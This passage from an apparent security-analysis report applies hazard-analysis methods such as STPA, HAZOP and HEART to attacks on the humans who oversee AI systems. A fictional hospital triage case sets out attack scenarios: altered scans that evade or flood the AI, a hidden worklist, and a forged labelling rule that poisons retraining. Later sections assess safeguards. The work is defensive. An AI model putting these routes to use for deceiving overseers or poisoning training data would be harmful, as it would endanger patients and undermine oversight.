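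Bribery also belongs in the last column, because the clerk would lose the bribe by refusing the false invoice. Asking "who" helps the analyst set priorities. Anyone who can send the company an invoice can try to hide text in it, but only an insider can punish the clerk for working slowly. She still needs ordinary threat analysis to estimate how likely an attempt is and how much money or effort it would take.

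The same table works for people who never operate the running system, though the control structure may take more thought. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) points out that the human extension places the person at the top of the control structure, which suits supervisory roles. That position suits a developer who approves an agent's commands, but not a labeller, who supervises nothing while the model runs and takes instructions from her supplier. An analyst could draw her as one controller of the training process or as a source of information for it. According to Leveson and Thomas, confusing control with feedback in the diagram usually has little effect on the results, because the analyst examines missing, false and delayed information anyway.

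### Following a warning from screen to action

STPA covers a whole system. To study one warning or rule in detail, an analyst can also use the checklist in Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008). The checklist starts with a communication that should prompt someone to act for security, such as a warning, notice, status indicator, training course or written policy.

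Suppose an AI agent is about to run a command, and the system warns the developer that the command would send data outside the company. For the warning to work, nothing else on the screen can distract her from it, and no attacker can block or fake it. She has to notice it, keep reading long enough to take it in, understand it, and know what to do. If she learned the right response in a training course, she also has to remember it and recognise that it applies to this command. Finally, she has to be willing and able to act, carry out the action correctly, and be able to tell whether it worked.

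Failure at an early stage can make the later stages irrelevant. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never looked for the browser's lock icon. An attacker could deceive those people without forging the icon, so making it harder to forge would not protect them.

Cranor focuses on people who mean no harm, and suggests that traditional threat modelling may be better for finding weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Her framework places attackers mainly under "interference", where they stop a message from arriving as the sender intended. But an attacker can also cause failures at other stages, by exhausting the developer's attention with harmless warnings, choosing an action that is hard to understand, or threatening her so that she no longer wants to refuse. An analyst who uses the framework for security should consider how an attacker could cause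 a failure at each stage.

One of Cranor's questions about behaviour is whether an attacker could exploit a predictable pattern in what people do. Her example is passwords made from pictures of faces. Students tended to choose attractive faces of their own race, so an attacker who knew a user's race and gender needed far fewer guesses. The clerk who opens the paperwork only for large sums and new suppliers also follows a predictable pattern.

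The framework is part of a four-step process. The designer finds each point where security depends on a person, considers automating the task, looks for ways the remaining human tasks could fail, and tries to prevent those failures. If people still fail too often, the designer returns to the second step. Cranor notes that an imperfect automated check may look better once the designer knows how unreliable people are at the same task. Anthropic's test with planted commands, described earlier, gave a similar result.

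### Working through a task with guide words

Older engineering methods for finding human errors start from a description of the task. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), first developed for chemical plants, a team uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than" to consider how each part of a process could deviate from what the designers intended. In a human HAZOP, the team applies these words to what people do. For the step "compare the invoice with the order", "no" could mean that the clerk skips the comparison, "part of" that she compares only the totals, and "other than" that she opens the wrong order.

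SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) is more detailed. The analyst breaks the task into small steps and classifies each one, for example as an action, a check or a choice. Each class has its own list of possible errors. For each plausible error, the analyst records its consequence, whether a later step would catch the error, and how to prevent it.

| Method | Starts from | Particularly good at finding | Needs |
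|---|---|---|---|
| STPA with the human extension | Losses and a diagram of control | False beliefs, missing information and conflicting instructions | Knowledge of who directs whom, and expertise in human behaviour |
| Cranor's framework | A warning, rule or other message | The stage at which the message stops working | Knowledge of the users, preferably from studies |
| Human HAZOP | Steps in a task and a list of guide words | Steps done late, partly or on the wrong item | A description of the task and a team that knows the work |
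| SHERPA | Small steps and a list of errors for each kind | Skipped checks and errors that no later step would catch | A detailed breakdown of the task |

The guide words are useful because they make a team consider mundane errors that a broader analysis might miss but an attacker can exploit. For example, if the clerk sometimes compares only the totals, a fraudster needs to copy only the total from a genuine order.

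But these methods treat an error as a deviation from the intended task, and an overseer can cause a loss without deviating. A labeller who receives a false instruction may read every item, apply the rule exactly and submit on time. A human HAZOP would find the attack if the team had listed "receive instructions" as a step and applied the guideword "other than" to it. It would probably miss the attack if the task description began when the labeller opened the first item. In STPA, the diagram includes the instructions because the supplier uses them to control the labeller.

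Ceremony analysis, covered earlier, works well for a single approval request, but STPA can also include the manager who decides how many requests the approver handles.

### Can an analyst calculate the chance of human error?

None of these methods needs a probability, although some SHERPA analysts add a rough one. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), developed in Britain in the 1980s, produces a number. The analyst picks the generic type of task closest to the real one, which supplies a nominal error probability. She then lists conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, and she judges how much of its full effect is present, from 0 to 1. For one condition, the calculation is:

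error probability = nominal probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion present + 1]

Suppose approving an invoice is a routine, well-practised task with a nominal error probability of 0.02. The clerk is short of time, a condition with a maximum multiplier of 11, and the analyst judges that 40% of the full effect is present. The adjusted multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, so the error probability is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10.

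The result depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. If she had put the time shortage at 20%, the result would have been 0.06, and at 80% it would have been 0.18. HEART is still useful for comparing designs or deciding which condition to improve first, as long as nobody treats its results as precise measurements.

The 0.10 is the clerk's probability of error under given conditions. It is not the chance that an attack succeeds, because an attacker can choose or create those conditions. Suppose the clerk is extremely short of time on one day in ten and has plenty of time on the others. Her error probability is 0.22 on the bad day and 0.02 on the rest, an average of 0.04. If a fraudster knows when the bad day falls, or causes it by flooding her with invoices, he can attack when she is more than five times as likely to make a mistake as she is on average.

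HEART also assumes that the person has made an error. If a fraudster has placed a forged order in the company's records, a clerk can correctly match his invoice to it and approve the payment. Her chance of making a mistake in the comparison might still be 0.02, while the attack succeeds almost every time. A clerk who takes a bribe hasn't made an error either. Error probabilities also don't measure how often someone will attempt an attack.

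Leveson and Thomas reject this kind of calculation more generally because it assumes that failures follow a statistical pattern, which they argue is untrue of people and software. This seems too strong for ordinary work, where people's errors show some regularity, as the experiments on rare targets demonstrate. But the objection is sound when somebody is trying to cause the error. An analyst can still use HEART's list of conditions, such as time pressure or an unfamiliar situation, as a guide to what an attacker would want to bring about.

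### How strong is the evidence for these methods?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. In some of these comparisons, they say, the analysts didn't know that an accident had already occurred, and only STPA found its cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists a blind study that may be one of these. In that study, the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, used a reactor's emergency cooling system to test which methods could identify an accident.

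A blind test of this kind is good evidence, because the analysts can't work backwards from the answer. But the broader claims come from people who developed the method and teach it. A longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily better, since someone has to read it and decide what to fix. A fair comparison would have several teams work separately on the same system, and would measure how long each team took and how many of its scenarios later proved important.

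There is less evidence about overseers. The parking study shows that engineers can apply the human extension to an automated system supervised by a person, and can use it to compare designs. The study did not include an attacker or test whether another method would have found the same problems. Cranor called for more work to establish whether her framework is useful to security engineers. The case for using these methods against attacks on people therefore rests mainly on how well their questions fit the known attacks, and much less on measured results.

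A small company that is reasonably worried about cost can start with a small analysis, because STPA requires only one controller, one command and one controlled process, and Leveson and Thomas recommend beginning with a simple diagram and adding detail later. The company might begin with the approval that could cause the largest loss. Finding the expertise may be harder than finding the time, since their handbook strongly recommends including human-factors specialists when writing scenarios about people.

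The results also depend on the analyst. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. A fixed structure should make different analysts' work more alike, but an analyst who knows nothing about labelling suppliers may still not realise that a stranger could impersonate a team leader. Interviewing the labellers would help more than a fixed structure in finding such risks.

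The analysis has no natural stopping point. An analyst may still miss situations or causes, even though Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. Ten unsafe actions, six sources of information and the four questions about an attacker give 240 combinations, and each could have several explanations. An analyst can make this manageable by starting with the worst losses and grouping similar combinations. She can then say which combinations she has considered, but not that she has found every attack.

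In *STPD*, Harel (2026) raises the related objection that STPA assumes analysts can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. That assumption is especially doubtful for attacks on people, because overseers develop habits only after they start work. The clerk, for example, did not skip small invoices on her first day. An analysis done before launch would describe the checks she was supposed to make, so someone has to repeat it after overseers have formed habits that an attacker could learn.

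## What would such an analysis find in a hospital scan-reading service?

The hospital is fictional, though its figures resemble those of real hospitals. An AI tool examines every chest scan and flags those that look urgent, which moves them to the front of the radiologists' queue. A radiologist either confirms a flag, which alerts the emergency team, or overrides it and returns the scan to the ordinary queue. She can also override the AI by moving an unflagged scan forward, or suspend the system, after which the radiologists read scans in order of arrival. Outside labellers correct past readings, and the hospital retrains the AI on the corrected readings every month.

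The attacker wants to disrupt care and then demand money to stop. He doesn't need to harm a particular patient, because a hospital that can no longer trust its own readings may pay anyway.

### How realistic is the example?

On a normal day, the AI flags 40 scans, of which 11 are truly urgent, and the radiologists have time to read 60 scans promptly. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied a similar tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs at an American academic hospital. Its reported accuracy is 90.6% on scans with a clot and 89.9% on scans without one. At the same accuracy, the fictional hospital's AI would produce its 40 flags from about 300 scans a day, 12 of them urgent. It would miss one of the 12.

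Only 27.5% of the fictional hospital's flags are correct, whereas the American hospital's figures imply about 61%. The gap is plausible because doctors at the American hospital ordered the scans for patients they already suspected of having a clot, and 15% of those patients had one. The fictional hospital's AI checks all chest scans, and about 4% of them are urgent.

The workload is also plausible for a large hospital. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore hospital that reports on almost 400 chest X-rays a day, where radiologists accept or reject each AI finding. Trainee radiologists in the American study took 11 to 12 minutes per clot scan, so 60 prompt readings would take about 11.5 hours of radiologists' time. Monthly retraining is probably the least typical part of the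 example, since both real hospitals used commercial products.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The analyst lists three losses:

- **L-1:** a patient dies or suffers harm.
- **L-2:** the hospital has to turn emergency patients away.
- **L-3:** the hospital loses money to extortion or repairs.

Four hazards could lead to them:

- **H-1:** an urgent scan has waited more than an hour for a radiologist (L-1, L-2).
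- **H-2:** a patient's record contains a wrong reading (L-1).
- **H-3:** the AI in use misses more urgent scans than the hospital has agreed to accept (L-1, L-3).
- **H-4:** the hospital can't tell which of its readings are sound (L-2, L-3).

A one-hour limit is hard to meet. At the American hospital, patients with clots waited an average of 46.7 minutes for a first report during working hours, even with the AI's help, and a few waited more than three hours.

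*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applied STPA to a similar service but chose different hazards, such as a clinician relying too heavily on the AI or rejecting it altogether. Under Leveson and Thomas's rule, these are causes and belong in a later step. The study also excluded data quality and imaging equipment, and did not consider an attacker. That scope suits a study of interface design, but an analyst who copied it would leave out the labellers.

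In the fictional hospital's control structure, a clinical director sets staffing levels and reading rules. The radiologists control the queue by confirming, overriding and suspending. They see the images, the AI's flags, a worklist of waiting scans and a panel showing whether the AI is running. In a separate branch, the hospital's data team sends labelling rules to a supplier, whose team leader passes them to the labellers. The labellers return corrected readings, and the supplier reports how often the labellers agree with one another.

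Describing the structure shows that the labellers never learn how the AI behaves after retraining, and that the radiologists never see the labelling rules. A radiologist who notices that the AI has become worse therefore has little reason to suspect a false instruction.

| Action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
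| Radiologist: confirm | She does not confirm a correct flag (H-1) | She confirms a false flag (H-2) | She confirms before checking that the scan belongs to the patient (H-2) | Does not apply to a single click |
| Radiologist: override | She leaves an urgent, unflagged scan in the ordinary queue (H-1) | She sends an urgent, flagged scan back (H-1) | She moves an urgent scan forward after it has waited for hours (H-1) | Does not apply to a single click |
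| Radiologist: suspend the system | She leaves a faulty AI running (H-1, H-3) | She suspends a useful AI on a busy day (H-1) | She suspends a faulty AI after days of poor flags (H-1, H-4) | She restarts it before anyone has found the fault, or leaves it off after the repair (H-1, H-3) |
| Labeller: correct | He leaves a wrong reading unchanged (H-3) | He changes a right reading to a wrong one (H-3) | He corrects a reading after retraining has begun (H-3) | He keeps applying a withdrawn rule (H-3) |

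Suspending the system is the hardest action to get right, because both suspending it and leaving it running can cause harm. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which tools that reordered the worklist cut reporting times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for tools that only displayed a notification. The gains vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* mentions a hospital where the median time to detect bleeding in the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. At the American hospital, patients with clots got their reports 22 minutes sooner during working hours, but the AI made no significant difference at night or on weekends.

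Suspending the AI might even help some patients. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues modelled brain scans in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) and found that moving one condition forward can substantially delay other urgent conditions that the AI isn't looking for. But suspension would also remove the priority given to the first condition, so the hospital can't treat it as a safe default.

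### Misplaced trust: a missing flag

The attacker alters images on their way to the AI so that it overlooks a clot. The radiologist uses the AI's flags to decide what to read first, so the unflagged scan joins the ordinary queue. She believes that unflagged scans can wait, which is true of 259 out of 260 on a normal day. The patient waits for hours, and the radiologist may then read the scan too quickly.

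In the Singapore study, radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of 1,054 cases, which gives some reason for confidence that they don't accept everything the AI reports. But they added a finding that the AI had missed in only 3.1%. The AI may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have looked less carefully where it had found nothing. The study wasn't designed to measure diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show which. The median time spent on a normal X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds, although the radiologists had reported the same X-rays weeks earlier and now had software to help write the report. An attacker might therefore have more success making the AI miss a real finding than making it report a false one.

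The mammogram experiment described earlier is more worrying. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions came from a simulated AI with a high error rate, so these figures may not apply in a real clinic.

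A testable safety constraint would be that a radiologist reviews every unflagged scan within four hours and catches at least 95% of the urgent findings the hospital has planted in those scans. The hospital can choose a different percentage, but it should do so before the test.

Hagiwara and colleagues propose a different aid, a score for how closely several methods of explaining the AI's answer agree. Two methods that highlight important parts of an image had an average overlap of only 0.13 on 40 skin images, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers treat 0.4 or less as low, so a warning based on those two methods would appear on most images, and radiologists would probably soon ignore it.

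### Excess flags: 80 false emergencies

The attacker alters 80 routine scans so that the AI flags them. The radiologists now have 120 flagged scans but still have time to read only 60 promptly, so half of the flagged scans wait. On average, these include 5.5 of the 11 urgent ones.

This average assumes that the false flags arrive evenly through the day. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled one common arrangement, in which all flagged scans go to the front of the queue and radiologists read them in order of arrival. If the attacker's 80 scans came first, they would use up all 60 prompt readings and every urgent scan would wait. A hospital can instead rank flags by condition, but an attacker who imitated the highest-ranked condition would then delay all the others.

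The attacker has again used the path from the scanner to the AI, this time to corrupt the flags that reach the radiologist. Alert precision has fallen from 27.5% to 9.2%, but she wrongly believes that a flag is as likely to be correct as it was yesterday. She may soon conclude that the AI is useless and suspend it. The table shows why suspending it would be a mistake.

| Situation | Urgent scans read promptly, out of 12 |
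|---|---|
| Normal day | About 11 |
| 80 false flags, AI still running | 5.5 |
| 80 false flags, AI suspended | 2.4 |

With the AI suspended, the radiologists have time to read 60 of the day's 300 scans promptly, so the expected number of urgent scans read promptly is 12 × 60/300 = 2.4. Even during the flood, a flagged scan is more likely than average to be urgent. The comparison assumes that radiologists have no other information, but a note from an emergency doctor would help them find some of the urgent scans. An attacker with more resources could also eliminate the AI's advantage. In a simulation by Thompson and colleagues, the AI saved no time for patients with clots if it flagged every scan.

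The hospital could require a radiologist to look at every flagged scan within an hour, even with 120 flags in a day. It could test this by adding old scans to the queue during a drill. At the usual speed, 120 readings would take about 23 hours of radiologists' time, so the hospital would fail unless it had extra readers or a quicker way to take a first look.

### A false display: the empty worklist

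Here the attacker targets the path from the queue to the radiologist's screen and leaves the images and the AI alone. He tampers with the worklist so that some flagged scans don't appear, while the status panel still shows that everything is working. The radiologist believes that no urgent patients are waiting and turns to routine work.

The attack immediately delays urgent scans. The attacker can then announce the attack but refuse to reveal when it began. The hospital would have to check weeks of scans to find out which patients he had affected, which puts it in the state described by H-4.

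A suitable constraint is that the number of scans in the reading system must match a count taken directly from the scanners, and a supervisor must be alerted to any difference within five minutes. Testers can hide a dummy scan and time the response. The count has to come from a source other than the worklist because a count based on the worklist would also miss the hidden scan, just as a second screen at Natanz would have shown operators the same false readings.

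Such a check could be hard to run on real hospital records. Thompson and colleagues had to exclude 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the report's recorded completion time was earlier than the scan's, which staff had entered by hand. A check that relied on those times would raise a false alarm for about a third of scans, and the supervisor would learn to ignore its alarms.

### Deceived labellers: a rule nobody issued

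The attacker poses as a member of the hospital's data team and tells the labelling supplier that doubtful readings now count as normal. The labellers believe the hospital has changed its rule and follow the false instruction, which corrupts the feedback that the data team relies on. The supplier's report looks reassuring because the labellers still agree with one another. After the next retraining, the AI misses more urgent scans.

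A single rule can determine the labels of many scans. Radiologists in the American study marked 481 of 11,252 scans as indeterminate, and the researchers counted all of them as having no clot. That was reasonable for measuring reporting times, but counting them as positive would have increased the number of positive scans, which was 1,683, by more than a quarter.

The hospital could bar labellers from applying a new rule until the supplier has confirmed it with a named radiologist through a separate channel. It can test this by sending a harmless false rule and counting the corrections that apply it, which should be zero.

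Testing each retrained model before release would also help, but a small test could miss the damage. The American tool's reported 90.6% accuracy on scans with clots has a 95% confidence interval from 82.2% to 95.9%. A model that had become several percentage points worse could easily pass a test of similar size.

### Checking the hospital against a list of model attacks

An analyst with only a list of model attacks would start elsewhere. CyberDefenders' *Adversarial AI and Machine Learning*, a guide for security teams, lists six classes of attack taken from NIST and MITRE: evasion (altering an input so that the model misreads it), poisoning, extraction (copying a model), inversion (reconstructing training data), membership inference (finding out whether a person's data were used in training) and prompt injection.

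| Scenario | Does the list find it? | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | Yes | Evasion: an altered scan gets no flag | Why the radiologist doesn't look sooner |
| Excess flags | In part | Evasion: an altered scan gets a false flag | The queue, the delay and the temptation to suspend the AI |
| False display | No | Nothing, because the model works correctly | The whole scenario |
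| Deceived labellers | In part | Poisoning: wrong labels damage the model | The false rule and the misleading agreement |

The difference affects what the hospital would test. For the flood, an analyst working from the list might measure how often altered scans cause false flags. She might well report that 73% of attempts had failed, without realising that an attacker who tried 300 scans would get about 80 false flags. For the labellers, she might look for unusual labels in the training data, but if everyone had followed the same rule, the resulting labels might not look unusual.

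An analyst using MITRE ATLAS would do better than one using these six classes, because ATLAS has an entry on floods. But they would find the falsified worklist only if they thought to consult ATT&CK's section on industrial control systems when assessing a hospital.

The short list also shows that the hazard analysis left out patient privacy. Inversion and membership inference can reveal information about patients, which an extortionist could threaten to publish, so the analyst should add a fourth loss, L-4, the exposure of patients' data. The later steps of STPA would not have led her to add it, because they all follow from the losses she chose at the start.

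Prompt injection doesn't apply to an AI that reads only images. It would become relevant if the hospital added summaries written by a language model, as Hagiwara and colleagues did in their prototype.

### What the hazard analysis can't establish alone

The hazard analysis shows that altered images would be dangerous, but not whether anyone could alter them. That depends on the hospital's scanners, network and software, and on which flaws attackers already know how to use.

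Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, built a tool that looks for this information in AI-enabled medical devices. They think manufacturers know the device and the clinic well enough to manage the early steps of a security-focused STPA, but that the later steps need cybersecurity expertise. The tool identifies the technologies a device uses, looks up recently published flaws in them, and asks a language model which flaws could let an attacker feed the AI false data.

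The researchers tried it on five devices cleared by the American regulator. It retrieved 165 flaws and selected 57 as relevant, and the researchers confirmed 36 of those by hand. Fourteen of the confirmed flaws had no patch yet. Such results can change the hospital's priorities, since an attack through a known, unpatched flaw in its image viewer deserves attention sooner than one that would require an unknown flaw.

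The tool is less useful for attacks on people. It keeps only flaws that could change the data the AI uses, so it would probably discard a flaw that affected only the worklist. It also rejects flaws that can only make a system unavailable. Clinicians appear in its attack scenarios mostly at the end, when they receive a wrong result. Even for technical attacks, it can miss flaws because manufacturers keep some components confidential.

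Knowing the method of attack doesn't always lead to a defence either. MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, D3FEND, connects attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects they involve, such as files or network traffic. Its entries for *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* and *Erode AI Model Integrity* don't list any such objects yet, so an analyst would find no countermeasure suggested there for floods of flags or for attempts to make radiologists distrust the AI.

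### One hazard log

The hospital can combine both results in a hazard log, with one row for each scenario. The analyst enters the hazard and the unsafe action first, then looks for a matching attack technique. She also takes each relevant technique in the catalogue and asks which unsafe action it could cause. If she can't find an unsafe action, she either records why the technique doesn't apply or considers whether the list of losses is incomplete, as it was for privacy.

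| Scenario | Hazard and unsafe action | Closest catalogue entry | Question to settle | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing flag | H-1, H-2: an urgent scan stays in the ordinary queue | ATLAS: Evade AI Model | Can anyone alter images before the AI receives them? | Head of imaging technology |
| 80 false flags | H-1: a radiologist confirms too late or suspends a useful AI | ATLAS: Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Would anyone notice 80 altered scans in a day? | Lead radiologist |
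| Empty worklist | H-1, H-4: a radiologist doesn't confirm a flag she can't see | ATT&CK: Manipulation of View | Does the worklist software have known flaws? | Head of imaging technology |
| False labelling rule | H-3: labellers change right readings to wrong ones | ATLAS: Training Data Poisoning; ATT&CK: Social Engineering | How does the supplier check who sent a rule? | Head of the data team |
| Exposed patient data | New loss, L-4: hazards and unsafe actions still to identify | Inversion and membership inference | Can an outsider query the AI often enough? | Data protection officer |

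A full log would also contain each safety constraint, the date and result of its last test, and the version of the ATLAS catalogue, since a scenario with no match in one monthly release may have one in the next.

The owner column matters because these scenarios cross departments. A radiologist can't change the supplier's procedures, and the data team can't schedule more radiologists. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including one that warns doctors of infection in premature babies. They argue that the method can trace each harm to the people able to reduce it. For the false rule, an analyst would trace a missed clot back through the retrained model and the supplier to whoever wrote the labelling contract.

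The hospital should rank the rows by how bad the loss would be, then by how easily someone could carry out the attack, rather than by how well the catalogues cover them. The false worklist has only an industrial counterpart in the catalogues, yet it could leave urgent patients waiting without any sign of trouble. The false labelling rule should rank high because the attacker might need only one convincing message, whereas the flood requires him to alter 80 scans a day.

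The log can also help when an extortionist claims to have corrupted last month's labels. If the hospital has kept its earlier models and a dated record of every rule change, it can test the claim by comparing the models on scans its own radiologists have checked. Without those records it can't show that he is lying, so a false claim may work as well as a real attack.

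## Which safeguards protect overseers, and how well?

A hazard log shows managers which decisions an attacker could spoil, but they still have to choose which safeguards to fund. Many start by training staff to be careful, which did very little in the largest trial described below. Other safeguards reduce how much depends on any one overseer, improve the information overseers see, protect their attention, or protect them from bribes and threats.

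### Limits that hold even after a wrong approval

Limits on what an approval can do work equally well against deception, exhaustion and bribery, because they don't rely on the overseer's knowledge, attention or honesty. If the payment system caps transfers to a newly added bank account at £2,000, the company can't lose more than that on a false invoice the accounts clerk approves. An agent that works on a copy of a folder can't destroy the original, even if its user approves the deletion.

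*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* recommends several controls, including restricted tool permissions and fail-safe defaults, but it is a conceptual paper and doesn't test them. A company doesn't need a trial to know that a working cap on individual payments will block a large one, but it does need to know how much harm is possible below the cap. A fraudster could stay under it by sending 20 invoices for £1,900 each, so the system should also limit the total it pays to new accounts.

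Payment limits hinder legitimate work. A new supplier with a large first invoice will need an exception, and whoever grants exceptions becomes the attacker's next target. Delaying every first payment by a day gives staff time to notice a fraud, but delaying an urgent scan by a day would cause the harm the hospital wants to prevent.

### When two reviewers are worse than one

A second reviewer can check the first reviewer's decision (sequential review) or judge the case without seeing that decision (parallel review). The EDPS says that parallel review reduces the influence of the first judgement, while sequential review suits decisions that allow time for reflection. It gives no figures for how much either helps.

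The benefit depends on whether reviewers check as carefully as they would alone. The table uses invented figures for a reviewer who would miss 20% of false invoices working alone.

| Arrangement | First reviewer misses | Second reviewer misses, of those | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | – | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| The second trusts the first's approval | 20% | 60% | 12% |
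| Each relies on the other | 40% | 60% | 24% |

Reviewers can drift towards the last row even when nobody is lazy. The second reviewer mostly sees invoices that the first judged correctly, so she learns that checking rarely finds anything, just as the clerk learned to trust the AI tool. The first reviewer knows that somebody else will look. Parallel review may not solve the problem, because each reviewer still knows she has a colleague even though the first decision is hidden. A company can measure this reliance by planting the same kinds of error in invoices marked "already approved" and in unmarked ones, then comparing how many the second reviewer catches in each group.

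Two-person review, as in the EU's rule for biometric matches, makes bribery harder but protects much less against false evidence that both reviewers consult. The second reviewer should therefore use different evidence where possible.

Double review also takes more work, so unless the company hires more reviewers, each has about half as long for each case. It also delays more valid invoices. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of them by mistake, and either can block a payment, the share held up rises from 5% to 9.75%. Companies may therefore reserve double review for large payments, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Sending a random sample of smaller payments for a second review makes this riskier for the attacker. The sample has to be checked before payment because, as the EDPS points out, a later review may find the harm too late.

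### Changing what the overseer sees, and when

An overseer with a separate source of evidence can catch a false display or explanation. For example, the clerk could confirm new bank details by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. Number matching and consent integrity, described earlier, also reduce her dependence on what an attacker or a compromised agent tells her.

There is little direct evidence on how often overseers use a second source during an attack. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. If other kinds of evidence also help only when they are easy to check, a company should display a supplier's known phone number beside any request to change that supplier's bank details. This would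 probably help more than a policy telling a busy clerk to look up the number. An attacker might change the phone number on file first, so contact details need protection too.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested it with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

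| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, participants still gave more correct answers with forcing, but the drop in people following the AI was not significant. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex to use.

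Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, in which giving only part of an explanation reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's biasing influence. The methods were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, a group that also benefited less in the 2021 experiment.

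*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing how people approve an agent's work. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging the draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental workload. However, participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. The researchers say combining the two prompts may be useless or even harmful. Companies should therefore choose prompts by how many errors people catch, because the prompt users prefer may not be the most effective.

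None of these experiments tested overseers against an attacker who adapts. *AI Watchdog* reports no known tests of cognitive forcing against manipulation over a long conversation with an AI. Making a radiologist decide first would not help if the scan itself were false. Cognitive forcing could also make a flood worse. On the day the fictional hospital received 120 flagged scans, a 30-second wait for each would add an hour.

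### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray screeners rarely see real threats, so a technique called threat image projection inserts fictional ones into the images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners have to respond, and the software then shows whether they caught or missed the threat. The EDPS recommends the technique for people who oversee automated decisions, but cites no measurements of how much it improves detection.

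Planted cases plausibly help because they make targets less rare and provide feedback that ordinary work often lacks. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, adding 20 planted ones raises the share of targets from 0.1% to about 2% and increases the workload by only 2%. But the research on rare targets described earlier suggests that people mainly get better at finding the kinds of target that testers plant. An attacker would benefit from knowing which kinds testers leave out, so testers should vary the kinds they plant and add new ones after real incidents.

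Planted cases can also cause harm. A test invoice must not be able to trigger a payment, and a test scan must not delay a patient. Staff who have seen many tests may dismiss a real attack as another test. Anyone who can edit the list of planted cases could disguise a real attack as a test, so the company should restrict access to the list and record every change.

Managers should be careful about judging individuals on small samples. A reviewer who catches 45 of 50 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be between about 78% and 97%.

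### How well does security training work?

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of anti-phishing training with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Four groups saw training material if they clicked the link, and a control group saw only an error page.

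The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, as 1.8% of recipients clicked in a fake message about an Outlook password and 30.8% clicked in one about vacation policy. The hospital also required annual security training, but employees who had completed it recently were no less likely to click than those who had done it long before.

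One problem was that more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who left one unfinished. The interactive training may have worked, or more careful people may have been more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who completed a static training page showed no such improvement, but they accept that the question is still open.

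Approving an AI's output is a different task from clicking a link, and other training might work better. The EDPS cites research in which seeing an automated system fail during training reduced automation bias. But the doctors in the trial described earlier still accepted flawed advice after a 20-hour course. Overseers need training to learn how to stop a system or report a threat, but training is a poor main defence because an attacker can usually improve a message faster than a company can retrain its staff.

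### Protecting the person from bribes and threats

The case for safeguards against bribery and intimidation rests mostly on reasoning and on incidents such as Facebook's exposure of its moderators' identities. A supplier that hides reviewers' names from the people they judge should also store their identities separately from their work assignments, because an attacker may break into its records.

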